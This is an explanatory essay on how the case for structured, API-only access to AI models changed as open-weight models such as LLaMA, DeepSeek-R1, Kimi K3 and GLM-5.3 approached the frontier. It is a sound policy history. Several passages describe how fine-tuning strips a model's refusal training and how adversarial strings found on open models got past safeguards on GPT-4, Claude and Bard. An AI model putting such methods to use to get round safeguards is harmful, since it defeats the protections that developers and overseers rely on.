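# How the case for structured access to AI models changed as open-weight models approached the frontier

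## Open weights, closed models and the releases that narrowed the gap

Under structured access, people use an AI model through a service its developer controls, with limits on how they may use, modify and copy it. The alternative is to publish the model so that anyone can download it. Researchers developed the argument for structured access between 2019 and 2022, when a few companies held the most capable language models and no downloadable model matched them. From 2023 onward, companies in the United States, France and China published models that came closer to the best private ones, and advocates of structured access had to change their claims for it.

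### What a copy of the weights allows

A large language model, the type of AI behind ChatGPT, is essentially a huge collection of numbers called weights or parameters. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that an algorithm adjusts the weights as the model takes in vast amounts of text, and that much of what the model learns is stored in them. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own servers, while developers of open-weight models post them for anyone to download.

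The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven levels of access to AI models. They range from models that no outsider can use, through chat applications and programming interfaces (APIs, which let other software send the model requests), to downloadable weights and finally to weights published with their code and training data and no restrictions on use. Most downloadable models do not reach that last level, so the press's usual name for them, "open source", is inaccurate. Meta's Llama models, for instance, have restrictive licence terms and were released without their training code.

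Someone who downloads a model's weights can run it on their own machine or on rented servers without sending any data to the developer, which suits a hospital or a bank with data it may not share. They can also train the model further, compress it to fit cheaper hardware, study its internal workings and pass copies on. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists five distinctive properties of such models: broader access, more scope for customising, local use, the developer's inability to withdraw the model, and the developer's inability to see how people use it. Further training can also remove the model's safeguards, chiefly its training to refuse harmful requests.

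A customer of a closed model sends in text and gets text back. The customer cannot inspect or copy the weights, or keep using the model after the developer retires it. They can adapt the model only if the developer sells that service. The developer can monitor usage, close accounts and fix a flaw for every user at once.

In practice, the contrast between open and closed models is a little less sharp. The weights of Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026, take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026), and few individuals own hardware that could run it. Most people will use a model of that size through a hosting company. Kapoor and colleagues point out that hosts know which models their customers run, so some monitoring may still be possible after the weights are published. Developers also have incomplete control over closed models, because users find prompts that get around the safeguards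 and customers who pay for fine-tuning can sometimes weaken a model's refusals.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model on additional data to fit it for a task or change how it behaves. It needs far less computing power than training from scratch. Distillation means training a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Because it needs only the outputs, a rival can attempt it through a closed model's ordinary interface and may gain some of the model's capability even though the weights stay private. The frontier is the level of the most capable models at a given date, so an unchanged model can fall behind it as stronger ones appear.

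Much of the later dispute depends on marginal risk, which Kapoor and colleagues define as the extent to which an open model raises the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older tools, such as web search, already make possible. By this measure, an ability that sounds dangerous adds little risk if a web search offers the same help. Bengio and colleagues warn about applying the measure to one release at a time, because a series of small increases, each acceptable by itself, can add up to a large one.

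### From LLaMA to GLM-5.3

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four models, in February 2023. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril et al., 2023) reported that the 13-billion-parameter version beat OpenAI's GPT-3, more than ten times its size, on most benchmarks and ran on a single graphics processor. Meta gave researchers the weights case by case, under a noncommercial licence. By March, a 4chan user had posted them publicly. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called it the first public leak of a major technology firm's proprietary AI model. Meta sent takedown requests, and at least one online copy disappeared, but the file was already circulating.

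The leak showed how hard it is to enforce limits on who may hold the weights, and Kapoor and colleagues cite it as evidence of this. It is weaker evidence about structured access itself, because Meta had given the files to outsiders and no longer held the only copy. Researchers at Stanford fine-tuned LLaMA to follow instructions, then withheld the weights of the resulting model, Alpaca, while they consulted Meta. The newsletter The Batch, in *Runaway LLaMA*, noted the irony that bad actors would use the leaked model while conscientious researchers kept to the rules.

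Meta then stopped vetting researchers one by one. In July 2023 it published Llama 2 under a licence that let most companies build products on it. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) presented versions fine-tuned for chat alongside the base models. Businesses now had a reason to want open weights to continue. In December 2023 Mistral, a French start-up co-founded by former Meta researchers, released Mixtral 8x7B. With a second company publishing competitive weights, the supply would have continued even if Meta had stopped releasing its own.

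The largest version of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, followed in July 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports human evaluations in which it performed about as well as a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI offered through its API, and had mixed results against the newer GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Meta ran those comparisons itself, but a company could now download a model close to what OpenAI had been selling a few months earlier.

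Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, mattered because other people built on it. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, places the Qwen2.5 model of September 2024 close to GPT-4o, with about a sixth of the parameters of the big Llama. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026), who builds open models and argues for them, observes that researchers in the United States and China used to experiment on Llama but now use Qwen by default. Meta had led earlier, but Lambert also notes that every open model that caused a stir in the year to February 2026 came from China.

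DeepSeek-R1, published by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, cast doubt on the idea that a closed laboratory's methods would keep it ahead. In September 2024 OpenAI had shown o1-preview, a "reasoning" model that works through intermediate steps before it answers. Four months later R1 performed comparably to o1 on a number of benchmarks, according to Bengio and colleagues. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also described the method. DeepSeek trained an experimental forerunner, R1-Zero, on problems with checkable answers, rewarding it for correct results in the required format without prescribing how it should reason. Its score on a mathematics competition for American students rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training. DeepSeek also published several smaller models distilled from R1.

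Guo and colleagues concede that further fine-tuning could compromise a public model's protections. R1's practical effect is debatable. Cloutier and colleagues say nobody used it for economically valuable work, but they find the models of summer 2026 capable of many of the coding tasks that built Anthropic's business.

The first of these releases was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai gave to paying subscribers on 13 June 2026 before publishing the weights. Dataconomy, citing the news site VentureBeat, put its cost at about one-sixth that of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for similar coding work. Z.ai's description, which SemiAnalysis reproduces, advertised a permissive licence with "no regional limits". This gave users everywhere a cheap alternative to a paid closed service. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the model-hosting company Hugging Face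 used GLM-5.2 to investigate a security breach after the safeguards on American frontier models had blocked its requests.

Moonshot AI, a start-up in Beijing, unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Fortune (2026) described it as the largest open-weight language model available. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) dates the release of the full weights to 27 July, eleven days after the announcement. In Moonshot's own benchmarks, as Scientific American summarised them, Kimi K3 generally scored below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and on some tests below OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but it usually beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. These results put a model that anyone could download just below the best American systems on sale. In February, Bengio and colleagues had estimated that open-weight models lagged by less than a year.

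Z.ai, an open-weight developer, borrowed a practice from closed developers when it released GLM-5.3, announced on 14 August 2026. It judged the model so capable of finding and exploiting security flaws that it withheld the weights for two weeks and let selected security partners work with the model in controlled settings. It then published the weights, acknowledging that from then on it could not control how people modified or used the model. Z.ai's model page *GLM-5.3* (2026) attributes every gain over GLM-5.2 to training done after the base model was complete, and says that the hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". A dangerous capability can therefore appear in an open-weight line within two months, without a new base model and without the developer foreseeing its extent. The same page lists about 410,000 downloads in a month and 37 compressed versions, which gives a rough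 idea of how many copies a recall would have to reach.

### Who argues for structured access

Much of the early argument for structured access came from researchers around the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Toby Shevlane introduced the term "structured access" in a 2022 paper. *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, his summary on GovAI's site, uses OpenAI's handling of GPT-3 as its main example. Outsiders reached the model through an API, and OpenAI set rules for its use and could cut off anyone who broke them. GovAI's posts give their authors' views, not an institutional position, so "GovAI's view" is only shorthand for the views of a group of people who broadly agree.

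The laboratories that practise structured access also advocate it, especially OpenAI and Anthropic. Both now require organisations to register before using the models most capable of security exploits, according to The Batch's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a warning about open-weight models with cyber skills near the state of the art. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had already written that a world dominated by open weights could lead to "full AI communism".

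These companies also sell access, which is a good reason to read their arguments carefully. Cloutier and colleagues estimate Anthropic's annualised revenue at more than $65 billion, and describe the fear that open models, nearly as capable at a fraction of the price, would destroy the closed laboratories' margins. Shevlane acknowledged the commercial motive from the start, listing competitive advantage among the reasons a laboratory might keep a model private.

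A commercial motive does not make the argument wrong, though, and supporters of open weights have commercial motives too. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscriptions within days of launching Kimi K3 because it lacked computing capacity. Publishing the weights let other firms run the model for customers Moonshot could not serve. Kapoor's co-authors include staff of Meta, GitHub and Hugging Face, all of which gain from open models. The companies also do not divide neatly into open and closed, since OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025 while keeping its most capable ones closed.

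Some safety researchers who don't sell models share part of the concern. Bengio and colleagues recommend no particular policy, but they write that before publishing a model's weights, developers should test what a bad actor could do after removing its protections. A few officials are moving in the same direction. In August 2026, Axios reported that the Trump administration appeared to be weighing ways to regulate open models.

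Few advocates of structured access still claim that closed models can keep dangerous capabilities out of the wrong hands for good. Their later arguments are narrower, and many advocates hold more than one. The threshold argument is that most models can be published, and developers should withhold only the weights of those above a defined level of dangerous ability. The lead-time argument is that a capability will spread, but defenders can use the months before an open-weight model matches it to prepare. The continuing-control argument is that a developer that hosts a model can still monitor, change and withdraw it, and that this power is worth keeping even when comparable models are free to download.

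## The original case, 2019 to 2022: keeping dangerous capabilities from people who would misuse them

The threshold, lead-time and continuing-control arguments narrow an earlier claim that a developer can keep a dangerous capability from people who would misuse it, as long as it keeps the weights to itself. OpenAI came to this view in two steps, with GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020. Shevlane set out the theory in a 2022 paper.

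### GPT-2 and the staged release

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, could continue a prompt for several coherent paragraphs. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed possible malicious uses: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam and phishing. OpenAI therefore published only a small version and withheld the large model's weights, training code and dataset.

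In the same announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce GPT-2 and publish it, but said that withholding the model would initially limit how many organisations could do so and would give researchers time to discuss the implications. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey of large general-purpose models, likewise describes the aim as gaining time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. So a form of the lead-time argument was present from the start, though OpenAI's stated worry was misuse.

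*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages. It published versions with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November, and used what it learned from each release to decide on the next. Meanwhile, four research institutions studied the larger models under agreements that barred them from passing the models on or using them commercially, and required them to show OpenAI any paper 30 days before submitting it. OpenAI could also give a partner a secure interface for generating text instead of the model itself. It later sold this kind of access on a larger scale.

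The partners' results gave some grounds for worry. At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain showed people news articles written by GPT-2 and selected by a person. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reports that 72 per cent of one group judged these articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real New York Times articles. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reports that the company's detector was about 95 per cent accurate at identifying the largest model's text, which OpenAI considered too low to rely on the detector alone.

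OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model anyway. People had rated its text only slightly more credible than text from the version already available (6.91 against 6.72 out of 10), and the company had seen very little misuse. Solaiman and colleagues had monitored forums with a history of disinformation and hate campaigns and found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2. Few had explicit plans, and the researchers found no sign that those few had the skills or resources to carry them out.

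That finding covers only the people OpenAI could observe. Solaiman and colleagues concede that state-sponsored groups and other skilled attackers are very hard to monitor. The finding also doesn't show whether the delay prevented harm or GPT-2 was never very dangerous.

The delay kept the capability scarce only briefly. By August OpenAI had talked to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. None had published a full-size model, and OpenAI concluded that coordination was "difficult, but possible". Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had planned to publish a replica but decided against it after talking to other researchers. Two master's students at Brown University did publish one, partly to show how feasible replication was. By November other organisations had released larger models, and OpenAI completed its staged release mainly to give the field an example of one.

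Critics of the delay compared it with practice in computer security, where researchers usually publish the flaws they find after giving the software's maker a short time to fix them. One of the Brown students pointed out that this often takes about a month, while OpenAI was taking several. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Shevlane and Dafoe argued that the comparison is misleading. A software company can often write a patch within weeks and send it to every user. Misuse of AI tends to exploit social habits that can't be patched, such as trusting a familiar voice, as when criminals imitated a chief executive over the telephone. Publication therefore helps defenders less than it does in computer security. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do security more harm than good in a significant fraction of cases, though they did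 not count the other benefits of openness.

### GPT-3 behind an API

In June 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an API and kept the weights private. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons. The first was that sales would help pay for its research. The second was that the models were so large that few organisations could have afforded to run them. The third, which became the core of the case for structured access, was that nobody could predict everything people would do with the models. OpenAI therefore thought it safer to start with a few customers and broaden access over time than to publish weights it could not take back.

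Before a customer could launch an application, OpenAI had to approve it, based on how open-ended it was, who would use it and how the customer planned to deal with misuse. OpenAI worried most about applications that let anyone generate large amounts of text on any subject. It promised to cut off applications that caused harm through harassment, deception, radicalisation or spam. This caution also slowed access for outside researchers. Tens of thousands of people applied to the programme for academics, and OpenAI began with a very small number.

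Nearly two years later, OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reported that the company had detected and stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3. OpenAI had prepared mainly for political disinformation, but much of the misuse had not featured prominently in its plans, such as spam for dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. It had capped the length of the text customers could generate because earlier influence operations had relied on long articles, then found in a pilot study that the cap had little effect on violations. OpenAI revised its methods as it went, and ended the waiting list once it felt able to catch misuse.

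This is the best early evidence for hosting a model, because a developer that had published the weights would have had no comparable way to see or stop these uses. But the evidence comes from OpenAI itself, which counted the people it caught and did not estimate how many it missed.

### Shevlane's theory of structured access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) treats GPT-3 as an early example of a practice that already existed outside AI. Some laboratories print DNA to order and screen the orders, because a customer could in theory use the DNA to make a weapon. The customer gets the DNA but can't use the machine unsupervised. An AI developer can do the same with a model, and Shevlane asks what exactly the developer has to control.

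The first requirement of structured access is control over who may use the system, for what purpose and in what way. Some use controls are part of the software and others are procedural. A developer that does not want its language model used for medical diagnosis could remove medical text from the training data, which is a software control. Or it could vet users and refuse anyone who plans to diagnose patients, which is a procedural control and leaves the model's medical knowledge available for other purposes.

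Controls on how a model is used do little if people can remove them, so the developer also needs controls on modification and reproduction. Someone with the weights can remove safeguards by fine-tuning, and someone who also has the training code and data can retrain the model without whatever penalised unsafe behaviour. Shevlane argues that research on making a model safe loses much of its value if the developer shares the model in a form that lets anyone undo that work.

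A model is both information and a tool. Its weights are a file that people can inspect, copy and send to each other. On the right computer, they can also use it to write the end of an essay or sort social media posts by their politics. Most discussion of responsible publication had treated models as information and asked which parts to withhold. A developer that hosts a model can keep the weights private and let people use the model only in certain ways.

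Shevlane argues that withholding selected information cannot prevent misuse while still allowing good uses. Selective disclosure works for facts, since a government can disclose one fact about its arsenal and keep another secret. But weights and code are more like a weapon's blueprint, because they contain knowledge of how to do something, and the same knowledge serves good and bad ends. Shevlane therefore sees "no sweet spot" where a user knows enough for only the good ends.

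Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot whose replies were often offensive. Its makers published the model without the final piece of code that produces text. Users couldn't get any replies from DialoGPT without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online had full use of the model. Shevlane allows that people willing to search for the code may be more responsible on average, but withholding it is a very imprecise way to control what they do. Developers also cannot take back information they have shared or stop recipients from passing it on.

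By this standard, GPT-2 was selective disclosure, not structured access. OpenAI held back the larger versions because it thought the small ones were less useful for deception, but the small ones were also worse at everything else, and nothing prevented people from modifying them. OpenAI's public releases of GPT-2 tested a delay, so they provide little evidence of how well a hosted model resists misuse.

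Shevlane also considers controls on copies that run on the user's machine. A developer can encrypt the weights so that the model performs well only with a secret key, or make the model so sensitive to changes that fine-tuning ruins it. Self-driving cars may need such controls because they cannot rely on an internet connection. But Shevlane calls local control "an uphill struggle", because the user controls the hardware and the developer cannot see what happens on it.

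A developer that hosts its model has more ways to intervene. Besides monitoring use and closing accounts, it can limit the number of queries, offer different levels of access to different groups, and withdraw a capability that proves harmful. It can also let customers fine-tune the model, or researchers examine its internal workings, under supervision. Shevlane hoped that such services would recover some of the benefits of open-source software, and listed them among the main things still to be built.

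The 2022 paper already included monitoring, tiered access and revocation, which later advocates put at the centre of their case. The case has since changed partly in emphasis, because in 2022 these powers were mainly ways to keep a capability from people who would misuse it. Shevlane's summary for GovAI already gave a separate reason for revocation, the Collingridge dilemma, in which the effects of a technology become clear only when it is too late to reverse them. A developer that can withdraw a model can avoid the dilemma, at least for that model.

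Monitoring also had a known weakness. When Shevlane's summary appeared on a discussion forum, a reader objected that people with prohibited aims have every reason to hide them. The reply was that software could do much of the monitoring, but a user's queries and the model's answers would not always reveal the user's purpose.

### The premise that nobody offers the same thing without controls

Refusing a spammer access to one model protects people only if the spammer cannot get a comparable, unrestricted model from someone else. The argument depends on this condition, but the 2022 paper mentions it only briefly. Shevlane writes that if a system is easy to reproduce, other actors "will be able to share the system without these controls".

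The paper's answer is for the developer to control reproduction by keeping the weights and training code private, securing its servers against theft, and capping queries to hinder distillation. These precautions are sensible because the weights of a hosted model can leak. Stability AI, for example, began by hosting its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, and the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

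None of these measures affects a rival that trains its own model and publishes the weights. Shevlane's proposals for regulation could affect such a rival, since governments might set standards for how all developers deploy their models. But the paper presents regulation mainly as a way to make access decisions more legitimate and uniform, and does not say that structured access would fail without regulation.

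EleutherAI, a volunteer research group that Leahy had co-founded, was already building an open counterpart to GPT-3. Its *Why release a large language model* disputed the case for restricting access. It estimated that more than 99 per cent of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published the paper describing it, because the paper showed how simple such a model was to build. The group also listed six large models from other well-funded organisations and said that putting a model behind a commercial API had "many of the hallmarks of security theatre".

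The record up to 2022 supports EleutherAI's argument about training details and OpenAI's about timing. *Publication decisions for large language models*, a set of case studies, estimates that disclosing all of the training settings for a model like GPT-3 cuts the computing cost of replicating it by about 8 per cent, and EleutherAI did base its settings on OpenAI's. OpenAI had kept the weights private but published information that made the model easier to reproduce. Even so, the case studies found no model like GPT-3 whose weights were available outside its developer until Meta released OPT-175B in May 2022, about two years after GPT-3. In the meantime, AI21 Labs and the Chinese company Inspur had copied OpenAI's approach and offered their models through APIs. The premise was therefore roughly true while Shevlane was developing the theory.

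How much protection those two years gave depends on who does the damage. EleutherAI assumed that the most dangerous 1 per cent of actors would cause more than 99 per cent of it, and that they could build their own models anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe had argued for looking at wrongdoers as a whole. They thought publication most helps those in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use a piece of research but could not have produced it, and that published weights matter most to people who cannot afford to train a model. Solaiman and colleagues similarly expected their staged release to affect mainly the low and middle tiers of misusers. Neither side had data on how harm divides among these groups. If EleutherAI was right, access controls never achieved much. On Shevlane and Dafoe's account, the controls did limit misuse, but only until somebody else published comparable weights that people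 in the Goldilocks zone could use.

Shevlane and Dafoe had considered the excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing, and thought researchers should disregard it. Researchers should instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This is a good rule for a field trying to agree on a norm, since otherwise every laboratory can excuse itself by pointing to the next. But it doesn't help predict whether one laboratory's restraint will prevent misuse, because a misuser can download a similar model from any laboratory that declines to follow the rule.

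*Publication decisions for large language models* gave a 70 per cent chance that, over the next five years, at least one developer would both stay within a year of the best language models and want to spread their capabilities. But even EleutherAI said it would not release a model of truly unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because no one could know what it might do. Committed defenders of open release thus accepted that some models should stay private, but disagreed with OpenAI about whether GPT-3 was one of them.

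### Who decides who gets access

Shevlane discusses at length the objection that structured access concentrates power in the hands of AI developers. Developers may decide badly about who gets which capabilities, particularly when they make money from selling access, and they may not be accountable to anyone for their decisions. Critics raised this objection again in 2026.

Shevlane replies in part that developers need not make these decisions alone. Governments could forbid developers to supply a capability for a banned use, just as they forbid shops to sell alcohol to children. Governments or independent bodies could set standards for who gets access to what, and governments could also require developers to let outside researchers study their models. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* had similarly proposed that a neutral board choose who gets early access in staged releases,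 so that auditors would not fear losing access after an unflattering report.

Shevlane also disputes the assumption that spreading the technology spreads power, borrowing a distinction between freedom and power from the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld. A person who downloads a model gains the freedom to use it as they like, but no power over how anyone else uses it. Open release "democratises" AI in the sense of letting many people use it. It can get in the way of democratising AI in the sense of letting people decide together how society uses the technology, because no collective decision binds someone who has their own copy.

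Giving everyone access to AI does not necessarily help the least powerful most. Shevlane compares AI to handcuffs, which help the police because the police have the legal authority to use them. Similarly, an employee with access to a system for monitoring workers cannot use it to monitor the boss. A developer that controls access could refuse to serve a government that wanted AI for political repression.

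The distinction between a freedom and a power is sound, but it does not fully answer the objection. Having your own copy of a model gives you no control over other users, but it does free you from the developer's control, which people who distrust the developer may want. The handcuffs comparison also fits surveillance better than a general language model, which a small business or a university can use without any special authority. And Shevlane accepts that structured access by itself gives the power to the developer, and that the only way to share that power is to put the developer's decisions under a wider system of governance. No such system existed for GPT-3, and OpenAI decided for itself which applications to allow.

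## The first revision: restrict only the most dangerous capabilities

OpenAI put GPT-3 behind an API partly to deter spammers, harassers and propagandists. Once Meta and Mistral had published models that wrote equally fluent text, such people no longer needed an OpenAI account. Several researchers who favoured structured access then turned to the threshold argument that developers should withhold only the weights of models so dangerous that publishing them would probably do more harm than good.

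Two 2023 papers led by GovAI researchers made this case. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) set out when the benefits of restricting a capability outweigh the harms. Anderljung and Hazell then joined a much larger group to write *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), which weighed the risks and benefits of publishing weights.

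### What a restriction costs

Misuse of AI happens in steps. Someone acquires the means, uses them, and causes harm by some route, and then others respond. Societies usually step in late, by catching and punishing offenders, because by then they know more about what the person was doing. Restricting a capability comes first in this chain and is often blunt. A question about how to break into a network may come from a criminal or from the person paid to secure it, and the model's developer often cannot tell which. Almost any restriction therefore blocks some good uses, a problem that Anderljung and Hazell call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They express it as the product of two ratios:

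*Value ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)*

*Targetedness ratio = (% of misuses caught ÷ % of good uses caught by mistake) × (average effect on misuses ÷ average effect on uses)*

The value ratio compares the total harm a model does with the total good. The targetedness ratio measures how well the restriction singles out the harm. One sentence in the paper inverts this second ratio, but the description here follows the formula. If the product of the two ratios is above 1, the restriction prevents more harm than good.

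Suppose a model does ten times as much good as harm, which gives a value ratio of 0.1. If the developer withdrew it from everybody, use and misuse would fall by the same proportion. The targetedness ratio would be 1 and the product 0.1, so the lost benefits would outweigh the prevented harm. A filter that blocked 80 per cent of misuses and 2 per cent of good uses would have a targetedness ratio of 40 and a product of 4. Filters like this only last on a hosted model, and the calculation leaves out what people lose when they can't run the model themselves. Real tools are also often much less accurate. OpenAI's classifier for machine-written text caught 26 per cent of it and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of human writing, a ratio of just under 3.

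Anderljung and Hazell conclude that restricting a capability makes most sense when later measures would fail, the possible harm is very large, and the restriction leaves most good uses unaffected. Their best example is from chemistry. In 2021 two researchers changed MegaSyn, a drug-discovery program that normally penalises toxic molecules, so that it rewarded them. Within hours, on a 2015 MacBook, it had listed more than 40,000 toxins, some of which it rated deadlier than the nerve agent VX. It's hard to protect a population against such a weapon once somebody has made it. A developer that hosted the program could block the most toxic results, let researchers who work on antidotes apply for an exemption, and keep a log for the police.

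Spear phishing, in which a fraudster writes to a chosen victim while posing as someone they trust, fits the conditions poorly. A fraudulent email can read just like a marketing email, so a model that refused to write fraudulent emails would often refuse to write marketing emails too. Anderljung and Hazell still recommend that developers log suspicious requests and investigate users who keep making them. But under their conditions, a model's ability to write good spam is little reason to keep its weights private, even though spam had been one of OpenAI's main worries about GPT-3.

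Even the chemistry example is open to the objection that others could build the same thing, since the two researchers had built MegaSyn from public data and software. Anderljung and Hazell answer that it is still worth reducing the number of people capable of causing harm. This is a fair reply while people without access have to train their own model, which takes skill and effort, but it is much weaker once someone has posted a finished model online.

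### Which models to withhold

Seger and colleagues define highly capable models as those that perform well across a broad range of cognitive tasks, often as well as a person or better. Many such models would be safe to publish. The researchers would withhold a model if it posed a significant threat that outweighed the benefits of openness. Their examples are models that could materially help someone make biological or chemical weapons, attack critical national infrastructure or manipulate people very effectively. For a sense of scale, they cite earlier work that counts a harm as extreme if it kills tens of thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

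They avoid the word "frontier" because the frontier moves, and a model that can help make a weapon can still do so after newer models have overtaken it. Their threshold is therefore a fixed level of danger, whatever the best current model can do.

They do not define that level or claim that any model had reached it by 2023. But they thought it prudent to assume that the next generation might, and they quote Anthropic's estimate that models could seriously help with biological misuse in two to three years. Evidence from the following year did not suggest that open models had already reached that level. Princeton Engineering (2024) describes an experiment by the research organisation RAND in which people planning a simulated biological attack did no better with AI models than a control group with only the internet. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) also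 concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, though it wanted the government to be able to monitor the risks and act on them.

Seger and colleagues largely follow Shevlane and Dafoe on risk but add practical detail. A user could switch off the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion by deleting one line of code. Training the largest Llama 2 model cost Meta an estimated $1.7 million to $3.4 million, but anyone could run it for about $4 an hour. Open weights can also expose closed models to attack. Researchers used two open models to find strings of characters that make a model obey harmful requests, and the same strings worked on GPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard.

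Users who mean no harm can also create risk by not installing safety updates. Updates to ordinary software make it work better, so most people have a reason to install them. A safety update for an AI model often removes something the model could do before, so people who liked the old behaviour have a reason to keep the old version. Flaws in a widely used open model can then persist in all the products that other companies have built on it.

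### The benefits of openness and other ways to get them

Seger and colleagues accept that open source has so far done much more good than harm, and they examine three of its benefits. One is outside scrutiny, because more people looking at a model will find more problems, especially the complex ones that appear only when somebody modifies it. To get this scrutiny without open release, they suggest releasing models in stages, giving vetted auditors deeper access, and paying members of the public who report failures. When OpenAI tried a small reward scheme for ChatGPT, it received more than 1,500 submissions, but few described problems that its own testers had missed.

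Another benefit is faster progress, though the gain depends on the kind of work. Open weights help most with finding new applications, because thousands of developers can adapt a model to needs its maker never considered. They help less with building stronger models, since training one already cost $10 million to $100 million in computing. Safety research falls in between, because some of it requires only sending prompts, while research on a model's inner workings requires nearly full access. Seger and colleagues propose giving researchers special APIs and limiting downloads to recipients the developer has vetted.

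The third benefit is that openness spreads control over AI beyond a few companies. Like Shevlane, Seger and colleagues reply that open weights give the general public little say in how companies develop and release AI. Open weights can also strengthen the original developer, which can adopt outsiders' improvements and hire people who already know its tools. Seger and colleagues would rather spread control through citizens' assemblies, elected oversight boards and regulation.

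The substitutes work best for scrutiny, because an auditor with deep access can do most of what an outsider with the weights can do. But the developer chooses the auditor, and Seger and colleagues worry that companies would pick friendly ones. The substitutes do little to give users control. A citizens' assembly at a foreign company doesn't help a hospital or government that wants a model the company can't switch off. The proposals would make developers more accountable, but many people want open weights so that no company controls their access.

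Seger and colleagues qualify their main recommendation by saying that some models will be too risky to publish "at least initially". They expect such models to become safe to publish as society's defences and safeguards improve.

### How positions moved

Seger and colleagues write that sharing models, including as open source, remains valuable in most cases. Readers have sometimes taken their paper for opposition to open models, though. A guide from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes it under the heading "In Opposition to Opening Models".

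Over time, Seger put more weight on that side. In a 2024 interview, Hear This Idea's *Elizabeth Seger on Open Source AI*, she said that publishing would be a net benefit in the vast majority of cases. She had found that people on all sides could usually agree that some future system should not be downloadable, but disagreed completely about when it would arrive and where the threshold lay. She also thought people overstated how irreversible a release is. If the main hosting sites removed a model, most casual misusers would struggle to find it, though a determined attacker would not.

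By 2026 Seger was at the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation in London. According to a summary of an MIT Technology Review article in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), she said that the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power. In 2023 she and her co-authors had listed this benefit but stressed its limits. Her employer had gone further in *Open Source* (Tony Blair Institute, 2026), which urges middle-sized countries to build their AI strategies on open models and tools. Both positions are compatible with the threshold view. The institute's strategy depends on adapting and deploying models, and tells countries not to chase the frontier, so it would still work if developers withheld a few of the most dangerous models.

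OpenAI's public statements changed more sharply. In March 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that the company had been wrong to share its research so openly, and predicted that within a few years everyone would see that open-sourcing AI was unwise. A year later OpenAI told the NTIA that the best American AI ecosystem would include both open-weight models and models offered through APIs. On 31 January 2025, days after DeepSeek published R1, chief executive Sam Altman wrote on Reddit that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy (quoted in Neuron Makers' *Open Versus Closed*). The company released two open-weight models that August, after testing what hostile fine-tuning could make them do. A year later, Brockman warned about open-weight models with advanced hacking skills.

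The threshold view explains this record, since a company can publish weaker models and still object to publishing the most dangerous ones. Commercial pressure also explains it. Altman made his remark just after a free Chinese model matched one of OpenAI's best products, and he did not mention thresholds in it.

Some supporters of open models have also had second thoughts. Lambert wrote *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) after a run of critical software vulnerabilities that October. Lambert described this as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise, but also thought the strain on security teams looked like "the system working".

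### Thresholds in 2026

Thresholds are now a common idea in policy writing. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, notes calls to restrict capabilities above certain thresholds and keep smaller models fully open. In the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues want developers to test models before release but do not specify how much danger is too much.

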